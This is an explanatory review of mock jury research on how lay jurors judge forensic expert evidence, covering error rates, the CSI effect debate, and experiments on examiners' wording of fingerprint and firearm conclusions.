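# What Mock Jury Research Shows About How Lay People Judge Technical Evidence, Including Evidence From AI

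## How researchers study the way jurors judge expert evidence

In a serious criminal trial in the United States, twelve people with no special training usually decide whether the prosecution has proved its case. Part of the proof is often technical, such as an examiner's testimony that a fingerprint on a doorknob came from the defendant, or that a cartridge case came from the defendant's gun. The jurors must decide how much weight to give that opinion, although none of them could have made the comparison. Lawyers call such testimony expert evidence, which is opinion that a court allows because the witness has special knowledge. Forensic evidence is expert evidence from examining physical or digital traces.

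For decades, psychologists and legal scholars have run simulated trials to study how jurors judge expert evidence. The participants, called mock jurors, read, hear or watch a case and give a verdict that has no legal effect. Researchers turned to simulation because courts rarely let them into the jury room, and because nobody can rerun a real trial with a better expert to see whether the verdict changes. They have reached conflicting conclusions. Some think television has taught jurors to demand too much science. Others think jurors trust experts too readily or give statistics too little weight, and still others think jurors judge well when they get help during the trial.

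### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

The judge decides questions of law, including which evidence the jury may hear. The jury decides the facts and how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so it may believe an expert entirely, partly or not at all. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court required federal judges to check that an expert's method is scientifically valid before the jury hears the opinion. As amended in December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side calling the expert to show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

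This screening was looser in practice than on paper. Many federal judges left the jury to decide how much weight to give testimony based on thin data or a careless application of a sound method, as the rules committee's reporter recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Judicature, 2024). The committee tried to stop this with the 2023 wording. It explained in its official note that jurors may lack the specialised knowledge to tell whether a method is reliable, or whether an expert has claimed more than the method supports. Experiments can test this claim about jurors.

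### How often forensic examiners are wrong

The worry behind the amendment arose from DNA testing of old cases, which had cleared 342 convicted people in the United States by 2016. Many of their convictions had rested partly on testimony from forensic witnesses who wrongly told juries that a hair, a bullet or a bite mark tied the defendant to the crime with near certainty.

In 2009 the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, reviewed forensic science at the request of Congress. It found that nuclear DNA analysis was the only forensic method that had been rigorously shown to consistently link a trace to a particular person or source, according to the National Academies' release *'Badly Fragmented' Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul* (2009). Examiners had compared fingerprints for a century, but nobody had measured how often they were wrong.

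An error rate is how often a method or examiner gives a wrong answer on test items whose true answer the testers know. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of leading scientists and engineers, made error rates central to its report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). Fingerprint and firearm examiners largely judge by eye, so nobody can check their method step by step as they could a laboratory protocol. The council therefore recommended "black-box studies", in which researchers give many examiners many pairs of samples, some from the same source and some from different ones, and count the mistakes.

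Such studies existed for fingerprints, and PCAST accepted the method as valid. But the false-positive rate, the share of different-source pairs that examiners wrongly call a match, could be as high as 1 in 306 based on an FBI study and 1 in 18 based on a study by another crime laboratory. Firearms analysis had only one well-designed study, with an estimated rate of 1 in 66, and the council wanted more. Studies of bite marks typically put the rate above 1 in 10. Some examiners had been telling juries that their error rate was zero.

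Neither report had much effect on the courts. According to the account in Judicature, most judges followed precedent and kept admitting the evidence, which left jurors as the main check on it.

### Deferring to an expert or weighing the test record

In *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024), Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish two ways of listening to a fallible expert witness. A deferential listener adopts the expert's opinion. A rational listener accepts only that the expert stated the opinion, then considers how likely the expert would be to state it if it were true and if it were false.

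The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable a finding is if one account is true than if the rival account is true. A ratio of 100 multiplies the listener's earlier odds on the first account by 100, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

The statisticians Lund and Iyer show what a test record adds by imagining a juror-like figure called Alice, who hears an examiner named Bert identify the print on a burgled house's doorknob as the suspect's. Alice knows nothing about Bert except that he presumably has some skill. She estimates that he would declare an identification 8 times in 15 if the print were the suspect's and 2 times in 15 if it were not, so his opinion has a likelihood ratio of only 4. Bert then presents test results, which Lund and Iyer took from a large study of fingerprint examiners. The examiners declared an identification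 for 3,663 of 5,969 pairs from the same finger and, wrongly, for 6 of 4,083 pairs from different fingers. Alice's ratio rises to 358, although Bert's opinion is the same. Her ratio is below the raw ratio in the data, about 418, because a finite number of tests leaves her with some doubt.

Their second example is a firearms examiner who compares two cartridge cases and reports "inconclusive", which sounds like no evidence either way. In one black-box study, examiners gave that answer for 1% of the pairs fired from the same gun and 33.7% of the pairs fired from different guns. The answer is therefore quite strong evidence of innocence, and a juror who takes it at face value will miss this.

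As Lund and Iyer note, the same reasoning applies to an expert who only reads out a computer program's result, because the listener still hears a statement that may or may not have a test record. But Alice's reasoning is a calculation from carefully chosen assumptions, unaffected by boredom or a liking for Bert. Experiments are needed to learn how real people reason in her position.

### Inside a mock jury experiment

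Researchers build jury simulations in very different ways. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) describes its experiment more fully than most papers do, which makes the usual steps easy to follow. The experiment is about eyewitness testimony, but experiments on expert evidence follow the same pattern.

Researchers start by recruiting mock jurors. Papailiou and colleagues advertised on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and offered $2 for about an hour's work. Of the 504 people who went past the consent page, 143 gave up, mostly during the video. The researchers removed 26 more who had typed gibberish or finished impossibly fast, which left 335. Other teams recruit university students, who take part for course credit.

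The mock jurors are then shown a trial, in this case a film of 30 to 40 minutes about a robbery and murder at a petrol station, with opening statements, three witnesses, closing arguments and a judge reading instructions. Some teams do more to make the trial realistic. ISHI News, a forensic trade publication, describes an Arizona State University project on bite mark and fingerprint testimony in which attorneys checked the scripts for realism. The trial took place in a mock courtroom, where law teachers with trial experience played the lawyers and a forensic scientist played the expert. Cheaper studies put everything in writing. Mock jurors in *The Message or the Messenger*, a 2025 article, read short summaries of testimony from eleven witnesses, based on a real 1980s murder, before they read the expert's testimony.

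Researchers turn the simulation into an experiment by varying some feature of the trial between groups and keeping everything else the same. The readers of the 1980s murder all saw identical summaries and then one of five versions of the expert, assigned at random. Random assignment spreads trusting people, sceptics and former police officers roughly evenly across the groups, so a large difference in verdicts most likely comes from the feature that was varied. Papailiou and colleagues varied two features at once and so needed four films. In half of them, the police had run the identification line-up well, with eight photographs and an officer who did not know which one showed the suspect. In the other half, they had run it badly, with five photographs, leading questions and an officer who knew. In each half, the judge read a short standard instruction in one film and New Jersey's long new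 one in the other, which explains how memory fails and what a proper line-up looks like.

Finally, the mock jurors answer questions. Here they said whether the prosecutor had proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, then rated on six-point scales how confident they were, how well they had understood the judge and how much the eyewitness had influenced them. Researchers collect ratings as well as verdicts because a yes-or-no answer gives little detail, and because something that affects the ratings may not affect the verdict. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, summarises one such case from an Arizona State project led by N. J. Schweitzer. The examiner's experience appeared to influence mock jurors more than scientific testing of the method did, yet it did not seem to affect their verdicts. Self-ratings deserve particular caution. Papailiou's mock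 jurors rated their understanding of the instructions at about 5.5 out of 6 in all four groups, but their verdicts, discussed later, give little sign that they used the long instruction.

Mock trials leave out much of what happens in a real trial. Lawyers don't question the mock jurors beforehand and dismiss some of them. The trial lasts an hour at most and contains a fraction of the evidence that a real jury would hear, and the verdict can't send anyone to prison. Many studies also leave out deliberation, the discussion in which a jury works towards a joint verdict, because a group of six or twelve participants yields only one verdict. Researchers disagree about how far these gaps make the results a poor guide to real juries, and a separate literature covers that dispute.

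Studies that leave out deliberation can miss effects that appear only in groups. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) had mock jurors hear two opposing experts, one whose research was sound and one whose research was flawed, and then deliberate in groups. Individuals did better when cross-examination exposed the flaws in the research. Groups did better when jurors who already favoured the sound expert talked about source cues, which are features of the witness, such as credentials, that people use as a substitute for judging the testimony itself. The talk of credentials seems to have won over jurors whom the science had not persuaded.

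### Scoring verdicts that have no right answer

Usually nobody can say how often mock jurors reach the right verdict. In a real case, the truth about the defendant is often what the parties dispute, and in an invented case there is no true answer to check the verdict against. Salerno and colleagues add that the law treats the jury's verdict as correct more or less by definition. Researchers therefore can't tell from a 40% conviction rate on a filmed trial whether the jurors decided well or badly.

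Researchers can vary the strength of the evidence and see whether verdicts change with it. Salerno and colleagues called a verdict "scientifically accurate" if it sided with the expert whose research was sound, regardless of what had happened in the imaginary case. In *Limited not lazy*, Martire, Growns and colleagues (2020) drew on the 2009 and 2016 reports to define a high-quality expert opinion as one with a tested method, an examiner of proven skill, careful wording and open disclosure of limits. They pooled seven small studies with 746 participants, nearly all recruited online, and compared stronger and weaker versions of the expert evidence wherever a study had both. Mock jurors found the stronger version more persuasive. This is encouraging, but some of the differences were large. In two of the studies, the strong expert was better than the weak one on eight attributes at once, so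 the result doesn't show which attributes people noticed or whether they would notice one flaw on its own.

Sensitivity means giving strong evidence more weight than weak evidence. It is easy to confuse with caution. To see the difference, suppose researchers film a trial with a strong and a weak version of the same expert testimony, then add one of two warnings from the judge about such experts.

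| Invented figures | Convict on strong evidence | Convict on weak evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Warning A | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Warning B | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

Warning A has made jurors more sensitive to the quality of the evidence. They convict as often as before when the evidence is strong and half as often when it is weak. Warning B has produced a scepticism effect, in which jurors believe strong and weak evidence less but are no better at telling them apart. A study that tested only weak evidence would make both warnings appear to work, so the design needs all the cells of the table.

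New Jersey's instruction turned out to be a Warning B. Under the standard instruction, 26% of mock jurors convicted when the police had run the line-up well and 23% when they had run it badly. Under the new instruction, 12% and 9% convicted. Convictions fell by more than half, but the gap stayed at three points. With only about eighty people in each group, Papailiou and colleagues could have missed a small gain in sensitivity, but they were unlikely to miss one as large as the reformers had hoped for. Even under the standard instruction, the mock jurors barely distinguished a good line-up from a bad one.

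A scepticism effect prevents some wrongful convictions but also leads jurors to acquit some guilty defendants against whom the evidence was good, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which error one considers worse. A warning can do more harm if it makes jurors treat strong and weak evidence almost alike. In an older experiment by Edith Greene, which Papailiou and colleagues review, a shorter judicial caution cut mock jurors' convictions on strong eyewitness evidence from 41% to 7%, while convictions on weak evidence were 3% with or without it.

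Real Warning A results are rarer, but Pawlenko and colleagues found one in another study that Papailiou's team reviews. They had 293 students read a written murder case and gave some of them a 24-slide lesson on what makes an eyewitness reliable. Among students given ordinary instructions, about 30% convicted whether the identification was strong or weak. Among those given the slides, 55% convicted when it was strong and 16% when it was weak. The lesson covered much of the same material as New Jersey's instruction, so the format may have made the difference, although the two experiments also differed in their participants, trials and medium. It is also unclear whether the judge or a witness for one side would present such slides in a real courtroom.

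## The view that television makes jurors demand too much science

In 2000 the American network CBS launched *CSI: Crime Scene Investigation*, a drama about investigators who solve crimes with DNA, fingerprints and other laboratory evidence. *The 'CSI Effect'* (2008), by the Michigan judge Donald Shelton for the National Institute of Justice, reports that 30 million people watched the show on one night in 2006. By then many prosecutors were blaming it for lost cases. They said jurors now wanted a laboratory test for everything and acquitted guilty people when there wasn't one. If that is true, television produces a scepticism effect before the trial begins.

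### Two opposite complaints about the same programmes

*Investigating the 'CSI Effect' Effect* (Cole and Dioso-Villa, 2009) sets out the prosecutors' argument before testing it. According to the argument, jurors mistake the idealised laboratory on television for the real one, so they expect forensic evidence in more cases than the police can supply it, and expect it to prove more than it usually can. When the trial falls short, they acquit defendants they would have convicted on the same evidence before *CSI* existed. The complaint depends on this change in verdicts. Juries have always acquitted some defendants for lack of proof, so a juror who says afterwards that the case needed more evidence hasn't shown that television changed the verdict.

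The best-known example fits the argument badly. In 2005 a jury acquitted the television actor Robert Blake of murdering his wife, and the district attorney called the jurors "incredibly stupid". Prosecutors had shown motive and opportunity but had little forensic evidence. However, the jurors did have some scientific evidence, and it favoured Blake: investigators had tested him for gunshot residue and found none, which counted against the theory that he fired the gun. The prosecutors' complaint better fits a juror whom Shelton heard object that the police "didn't even dust the lawn for fingerprints".

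Some defence lawyers make the opposite complaint, that viewers may give too much credit to forensic scientists who testify for the prosecution, because the ones on television work for the state and are the heroes. *Should Judges Worry About the 'CSI Effect'?* (Cole and Dioso-Villa, 2011) calls this the "defendant's effect" and the prosecutors' version the "strong prosecutor's effect". Both could occur in the same viewer, who might acquit too readily in trials without laboratory evidence and convict too readily in trials with it.

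A weaker claim, which seems to be true, is that the programme has changed prosecutors, many of whom now ask potential jurors about their viewing, order tests that the case doesn't need, or call witnesses to explain why there are no fingerprints. People have used this as proof that verdicts changed too. In 2005 the chief prosecutor of Maricopa County, Arizona, published a survey of the county's prosecutors and announced that the show had a real impact on justice, though the same study, as Cole and Dioso-Villa point out, found that verdicts had "not yet noticeably changed from guilty to not guilty". Surveys of lawyers' opinions are also weak evidence because a prosecutor who has just lost a case is a poor judge of why the jury acquitted.

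### What people called for jury duty expect

For *A Study of Juror Expectations and Demands Concerning Scientific Evidence* (2006), Shelton, Kim and Barak gave a questionnaire to 1,027 people who had reported for jury duty in Washtenaw County, around the university city of Ann Arbor, but had not yet been involved in a trial. Respondents said how often they watched 33 crime and law programmes and which of seven types of evidence they would expect the prosecutor to present in seven kinds of case. The researchers classed the 42% who watched *CSI* at least occasionally as *CSI* viewers.

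Ann Arbor is well educated and mostly white, so the team repeated the survey in Wayne County, which includes Detroit. *An Indirect-Effects Model of Mediated Adjudication* (Shelton, Kim and Barak, 2009) reports that large numbers of people in both surveys expected scientific evidence.

| | Washtenaw County, 2006 (1,027 people) | Wayne County, 2008–09 (1,219 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Expect scientific evidence of some kind in every criminal case | 46% | 58% |
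| Expect DNA evidence in every criminal case | 22% | 42% |
| Expect DNA evidence in a murder case | 46% | 75% |
| Expect DNA evidence in a rape case | 73% | 89% |
| Expectations on which viewers and non-viewers differed | 21 of 49 | 13 of 49 |
| Likely verdicts on which viewers and non-viewers differed | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

Some of these expectations are sensible. In Washtenaw County, 71% expected fingerprints in a burglary case and only 12% expected DNA in a theft case, which roughly matches where a competent police force would look for each. Some people wanted DNA in every criminal case, which is harder to defend because in some cases nobody could have left any.

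Viewers expected somewhat more evidence of nearly every kind than non-viewers did. The widest gap in the Washtenaw survey was for circumstantial evidence in criminal cases generally, which is not scientific evidence. Perhaps people who watch a lot of crime drama picture trials as having more evidence overall. Shelton and colleagues suggest that these viewers may also know more about how the police investigate.

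### Expecting evidence and refusing to convict without it

Jurors who expect evidence are predicting what the prosecutor will present. They can expect DNA evidence in a murder trial, learn that there is none, and still convict on the testimony of two credible witnesses. The prosecutors' complaint holds only if jurors refuse to convict without laboratory evidence.

Shelton and colleagues tested this view by giving people Michigan's standard instruction on reasonable doubt and thirteen one-sentence cases without the scientific evidence in question. Each person chose one of five answers ranging from guilty to not guilty, with "I am not sure what I would do" in the middle. About half gave the unsure answer, which is the right one for someone who hasn't heard the trial. Among the rest, testimony was usually enough for a guilty answer. In a murder case with an eyewitness and no scientific evidence,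 32% of all respondents leaned towards guilty and 17% towards not guilty.

There were two exceptions. When the prosecutor had only circumstantial evidence, about 40% leaned towards acquittal and fewer than 10% towards conviction. In a rape case resting on the complainant's testimony, 26% leaned towards acquittal and 14% towards conviction. The same two exceptions appeared in Wayne County. The researchers conclude that jurors demand science in such cases, but the design doesn't fully support that. No version of the circumstantial case included a laboratory result, so the study can't show how many of those who leaned towards acquittal wanted science and how many just thought the case was weak.

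Television explained almost none of this. On a scale from 2 (guilty) to −2 (not guilty), viewers and non-viewers in Washtenaw County differed in four of the thirteen cases, by about a tenth of a point each time. One of these differences passed the usual statistical test. The other three passed a looser test, which about one in thirteen comparisons would pass by chance.

In a summary for the National Institute of Justice, Shelton calls these four differences inconsistent because viewers were *less* willing to convict in a rape case without DNA. The original article reports that they were more willing, at −0.06 compared with −0.15 for non-viewers. If the original is right, all four differences contradict the prosecutors' version. In fact, the average viewer was slightly closer to a guilty verdict in all thirteen cases. The same people answered every question, so the thirteen results aren't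 independent, and the gaps are tiny. Still, these figures give prosecutors no reason to keep *CSI* fans off the jury.

### The "tech effect"

Shelton and colleagues attribute the high expectations to what they call a "tech effect", in which people who live among computers, mobile phones and news of DNA breakthroughs expect the police to use technology that is just as good. In Wayne County, 71% of respondents believed that the local police had DNA analysis available, and 45% thought they should use it in every criminal case.

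To test the idea, the researchers looked at what predicted people's expectations in all 49 combinations of crime and evidence, holding age, education, income and other personal characteristics constant. Owning a phone with internet access, which in early 2009 was a sign of being a keener user of technology, predicted expectations in 19 of the 49. Watching *CSI*-type dramas did so in 10, and following crime news across several media in 8. The total amount of crime and justice television a person watched, of every kind, was the best predictor, doing so in 32.

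Support for a tech effect is mixed. Phone ownership was the only direct measure of technology, and it was a much weaker predictor of expectations than television. The results could equally mean that crime programmes in general raise expectations, or that people who like crime stories both watch more of them and expect more evidence at trial. The analysis also didn't examine whether phone owners would vote differently.

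Lodge and Zloteanu (2020) tested both effects in *Jurors' expectations and decision-making*. They gave mock jurors a newspaper with an article about forensics, technology or a neutral topic, then had them judge two crimes. The articles made no difference to the verdicts. One article is a weak substitute for years of television or a lifetime with gadgets, though, so the result is better evidence about brief exposure than about either effect.

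Cole and Dioso-Villa argue that a tech effect would not be a problem, because laboratories can do far more than they could a century ago and jurors ought to expect more of them. On this view, only a rise in expectations beyond what real progress justifies would matter, and such a rise is very hard to measure.

If people's own devices shape what they expect of the police, jurors who use AI every day may start to wonder why no one used it to analyze the security footage. This is only an inference from the Michigan work, in which people answered questions about computers, phones and satellite navigation.

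### Experiments with a trial in them

Several researchers have tested viewers on cases described in more than one sentence. Podlas (2006), in *CSI Effect*, gave 306 university students a rape case in which the only issue was consent. Forensic evidence couldn't have settled it, and Podlas took "not guilty" to be the legally correct verdict. Frequent viewers who acquitted were no more likely than others who acquitted to give the lack of forensic evidence as their reason. Podlas thought the data, if anything, hinted that viewers were a little readier to convict, which is the defence lawyers' version of the effect.

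Shelton and colleagues object that Podlas gave the students no "not sure" option and left the guilty verdicts out of the analysis. They also suspect that jurors in rape cases want scientific reassurance whatever they watch, which would make a rape case a poor test for an effect of television. Podlas then ran a larger study, in which 538 mock jurors deliberated in small groups about two crimes where forensic evidence was neither necessary nor mentioned. Cole and Dioso-Villa report that the viewers were again no more likely to acquit.

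Schweitzer and Saks did find a difference between viewers and non-viewers of *CSI* in 2007. They had 48 students read a trial in which the key evidence was a hair from the crime scene and the forensic witness overstated what a hair comparison can prove. Viewers thought they understood forensic science better than non-viewers did, and they were more critical of the hair evidence. The researchers took this as indirect support for the prosecutors' version, since comparing hairs under a microscope is less impressive than the techniques the programme shows. But the viewers' criticism could be good judgement, since overstated hair testimony has helped to convict innocent people. In another experiment, with 140 students, viewers were also more alert to possible flaws in a forensic test. Both results count against the defence lawyers' fear that viewers believe any forensic scientist. However, the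 samples are small, and viewers and non-viewers in the hair experiment didn't differ reliably in their verdicts.

The amount of television people watch may be the wrong thing to measure, since a person can watch *CSI* every week and think it nonsense. In 2017 psychologists at Carleton University in Canada therefore measured how realistic people think television is. Their 282 online mock jurors read a murder trial in which the prosecution had either strong or weak evidence from DNA, fingerprints or an eyewitness. Jurors who thought television more realistic convicted more often, whatever the type of evidence, whereas the prosecutors' version of the view predicts that they would acquit more often when there was no DNA.

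This is one of the few effects on verdicts in the literature, but it is small and the opposite of what prosecutors claim. It doesn't quite match the defence version either, since people who thought television was realistic were more willing to convict on eyewitness testimony alone. They rated eyewitnesses, fingerprints and DNA more highly. The scale covered television in general, including how realistic its romances are, so it may have identified people who trust whatever they are told.

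Television might matter more once jurors deliberate, because a single devoted viewer could tell the others what the police should have done. Klentz, Winters and Chapman (2020), in *The CSI Effect and the impact of DNA evidence on mock jurors*, tested this with a design that covers both complaints. Their 178 students, divided into low, moderate and high viewers of crime drama, read a burglary case with DNA evidence that pointed to guilt, DNA evidence that pointed to innocence, or no DNA evidence. Viewing had a limited effect on individuals, though not on their verdicts, and the effect weakened once they deliberated. Viewing also did not affect how guilty people thought the defendant was when the DNA was incriminating, which is where defence lawyers expect it to. In the group discussions, the researchers found little sign that television affected how people talked about DNA or whether they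 mentioned missing evidence.

Some people do seem to insist on forensic evidence, as prosecutors say. Klentz, Hale and colleagues (*Mock Jurors' Need for Forensic Evidence*, 2021) measured this need in 863 online mock jurors. Those with a high need expected more from the prosecution and rated the defendant less guilty. But the need was unrelated to watching crime drama, so prosecutors can't identify these jurors by asking about television.

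The defence version of this view, that television makes jurors trust forensic science too much, now appears mostly as an explanation researchers offer for their findings. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom* (2025), mock jurors handled a printed model of human bones and made "finger guns" to work out how the shot was fired. Even those who felt uncomfortable with the model thought highly of it as evidence, and the researchers connect this with the CSI effect. Television may have contributed, but people might well trust an object they can hold in their hands even without its influence.

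### Acquittals before and after the programme

If television were leading juries to acquit guilty people, acquittal rates should have risen after CSI began in 2000. Cole and Dioso-Villa asked the courts of all fifty states for their records. Eight states, including California, Texas and New York, could supply acquittal rates for serious crimes from both before and after the programme began, as could the federal courts. Together they provided 132 yearly rates from between 1986 and 2008.

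The researchers first treated each state's yearly acquittal rate as one observation and found no significant change after 2000, or after 2001, 2002 or 2003 in case the programme took time to influence jurors. That method gives Vermont the same weight as California, so they also pooled all the individual verdicts. The pooled data showed a small, significant rise in acquittals in the first years of the programme. But acquittals had already started rising in 1997, and the rise disappeared when the researchers compared the later years with 2000 alone. The federal acquittal rate fell to 11% in 2005 and stayed there for the next two years. Acquittal rates varied far more between states than between years.

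These figures rule out a large and lasting rise in acquittals, but not a small effect or two opposite effects that cancel out. Prosecutors may also have adapted by dropping cases that had no forensic evidence or by explaining its absence better, so the programme could have changed jurors without changing the acquittal rate. If so, it would be almost impossible to refute the prosecutors' claim with court records. The experiments matter more here because prosecutors can't drop cases from them, and the experiments don't show the effect either.

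### When doubt about a missing test is reasonable

An acquittal for lack of forensic evidence can be justified, though prosecutors often talk as if it must be a mistake. The state has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and Shelton argues in his article for the National Institute of Justice that jurors may reasonably doubt a case when the prosecution chose not to run a test that could have shown guilt or innocence.

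How much doubt is reasonable depends on what the test would have shown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a burglar who climbed through a certain window would leave usable fingerprints 60% of the time. The police dust the frame and don't find the defendant's prints. That result had a 40% chance if the defendant did it and close to 100% if someone else did, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.4 and the odds of guilt should fall by more than half. If the police never dusted, jurors learn nothing about who climbed through the window, but they learn something about the police investigation. How much that matters depends on why nobody looked. It matters more if the officer had already settled on a suspect than if the officer had forty burglaries to handle that week.

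In some rape cases, both people agree that they had sex and disagree about consent. A DNA match would be just as likely on either account, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the jury loses nothing if the test is left out. Yet 21.5% of the people Shelton and colleagues surveyed in Washtenaw County leaned towards acquittal in a rape case with testimony and no DNA. The survey question didn't say whether consent was the issue, so some may have reasonably doubted the case because they imagined an unknown attacker. Shelton and colleagues think many were simply reluctant to choose between one person's word and another's. This result is the strongest evidence in either survey of a misplaced demand for science, and non-viewers were if anything slightly more prone to it.

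Courts have acted as though the effect were real. Ohio's standard jury instructions now refer to *CSI* by name, and a judge in Baltimore wrote an instruction telling jurors that the state doesn't have to produce scientific evidence. Such instructions may do little. In the 2021 study by Klentz and colleagues, instructions meant to correct jurors' perceived need for forensic evidence had no effect. Judges also generally let prosecutors call witnesses to explain why a test found nothing or why nobody ran one. This testimony can lead jurors to discount a negative result too much. In a simulated trial that Cole and Dioso-Villa describe, a laboratory had tested for a suspected date-rape drug and found none. Once a witness had explained the negative result, the mock jurors gave it no weight, although it should have counted at least slightly in the defendant's favour.

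## The view that jurors trust technical experts too easily

*Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023) begins with the case of Ledura Watkins, who was 19 when police accused him of murdering a schoolteacher. The only physical evidence against him was a single hair from the scene. A forensic expert told the jury that it was similar to Watkins's hair, that he held this opinion with "reasonable scientific certainty", and that in thousands of hair analyses he "had never been wrong". The jury convicted Watkins in 1976, and he stayed in prison until 2017.

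Many researchers worry that jurors trust forensic science too easily, though some prosecutors complain that *CSI* has made them too skeptical. These researchers think jurors come to court already trusting forensic methods, and often keep that trust even when nobody has tested the method or the examiner claims far more than it can support. On this view, jurors fall back on their prior beliefs and their impression of the witness. If so, a sincere but mistaken examiner can do as much damage as a dishonest one, and cross-examination, which the law relies on to expose weak evidence, may not undo the damage.

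### What people believe before the expert speaks

Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, asked participants in two experiments whether each person's fingerprints are unique. About 93% said yes in one and 94.5% in the other. Participants in the second experiment also rated the reliability of fingerprint identification, giving it an average of 4.4 out of 6.

Every fingerprint may well be unique, but an examiner can still match prints wrongly, just as people misidentify strangers in blurred photographs even though every face is different. An examiner compares a clean print taken at a police station with a partial, often smudged one from a crime scene, so the result depends on how much detail survived and how good the examiner is. Someone who concludes that the examiner can't have confused two prints because no two are alike has ignored both factors.

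People also seem to assume that the examiner is good at the job. Mitchell and Garrett (2019), in *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, concluded that jurors take an examiner's proficiency for granted unless told otherwise. In *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett told some mock jurors how the examiner had scored on blind proficiency tests, in which a laboratory slips test items into an examiner's ordinary work. Jurors who heard about a high score were no more likely to convict than jurors who heard nothing about proficiency, as one would expect if people already assumed the examiner was highly proficient.

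Jurors don't extend this trust to every forensic method. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) gave 897 online participants written testimony about either a fingerprint comparison or a voice comparison, a technique few of them would have known. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher with the fingerprint testimony. So jurors have beliefs about particular methods, and those beliefs may depend more on familiarity than on any record of accuracy.

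### Rewording the match

Some American judges have responded to scientific criticism of firearms comparison by restricting what examiners may say. *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) lists several such rulings. One judge allowed an examiner to say only that a match was "more likely than not", and others required "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty". *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) describes a stricter ruling that allowed the examiner to say at most that the gun "cannot be excluded" as the source of a cartridge case. All these judges assumed that jurors would notice the difference in wording.

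Garrett and Mitchell tested the assumption for fingerprints. They recruited 1,252 people online, about half from the United States and most of the others from India, and had them read a few sentences about a masked man who robbed a convenience store. The police arrested someone nearby, but the clerk couldn't identify him. One group read only this. Each of the other fifteen groups also read one version of a fingerprint examiner's testimony, usually based on real trials or professional guidelines. Everyone rated how likely it was that the defendant was the robber, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). Those who read the testimony also estimated the probability that the defendant had left the print.

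| What the examiner told the court | Defendant was the robber (1–7) | Defendant left the print |
|---|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 3.16 | not asked |
| The print matched the defendant's thumb | 4.54 | 64% |
| It was his, and another source was a "practical impossibility" | 4.36 | 66% |
| It was his, and the chance of two people sharing a print was 1 in 10 to the 86th power | 4.57 | 67% |
| It was his, but it could have come from someone else | 3.50 | 49% |
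| The defendant could not be excluded | 3.56 | 50% |
| The comparison was inconclusive | 3.03 | 38% |
| The print came from someone else | 3.06 | 42% |

Citing a number larger than the count of all the fingers on Earth, as a former FBI supervisor had done at a hearing, had little more effect than the word "matched" alone. Across all the versions, plain matches averaged 4.38 and embellished ones 4.45. Garrett and Mitchell think people sort the testimony into "match" or "no match" and ignore the rest. This is partly reassuring, because examiners gained almost nothing by exaggerating, but it also means that courts gain little by forbidding exaggeration. In the second experiment, the stronger wording did make people slightly more confident in their judgement of guilt, which might matter when jurors deliberate.

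In *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) gave 1,420 people a synopsis of a criminal case with one of seven conclusions from a firearms examiner. Compared with an inconclusive result, a match roughly tripled the rate of guilty verdicts, whether the examiner simply identified the gun or did so to a "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty". The one exception among the match wordings was "cannot be excluded", which doubled the rate. The examiner who used it also said that some of the marks agreed and suggested the same gun, so mock jurors had a reason to treat the conclusion as mild evidence of guilt.

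In a second study with 1,260 people, the same researchers had a defence lawyer cross-examine the examiner in some versions. This did not consistently lead people to discount the testimony. According to CSAFE, the US research centre on forensic statistics where the three worked, they concluded that examiners have no excuse for overstatement, because they can speak more carefully without losing credibility or convictions, but that careful wording by itself won't make jurors more careful.

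Other experiments have found that cross-examination has some effect. In *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence* (Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper, 2025), cross-examination about criticisms of firearms evidence made jurors less certain, and further questioning by the side that called the expert didn't restore their certainty. Crozier and colleagues found that cross-examination cut guilty votes when the examiner had scored badly on blind tests. A poor score gives jurors a specific reason to doubt the witness, which may persuade them more than general doubts about the field. It may also be easier to lower a juror's certainty than to change a verdict.

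A follow-up by Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025), *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, tested "consistent with", another phrase that courts have used as a compromise. The phrase is literally a weak claim, because the marks on a bullet can be consistent with many guns. Yet 47.6% of participants convicted when the examiner used it, compared with 47.3% for a full identification and 32.7% for "cannot exclude". Stetson University's *Words Count* (2025), a note for people who teach trial advocacy, reports that a judge in Cook County, Illinois relied partly on this research in July 2025 when barring a firearms examiner's opinion. The judge let the prosecution show only that the cartridge cases were all of the same calibre.

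Lay people may rank these phrases differently from experts. Garrett and Mitchell describe a 2008 experiment by McQuiston-Surrett and Saks, in which a dentist gave evidence about a bite mark. Mock jurors found "matched" and "consistent with" more powerful than "probable" or "reasonable scientific certainty", though dentists intend the last two as the stronger claims. Jurors may also reason that the prosecution wouldn't call an expert to say something that is true of thousands of guns.

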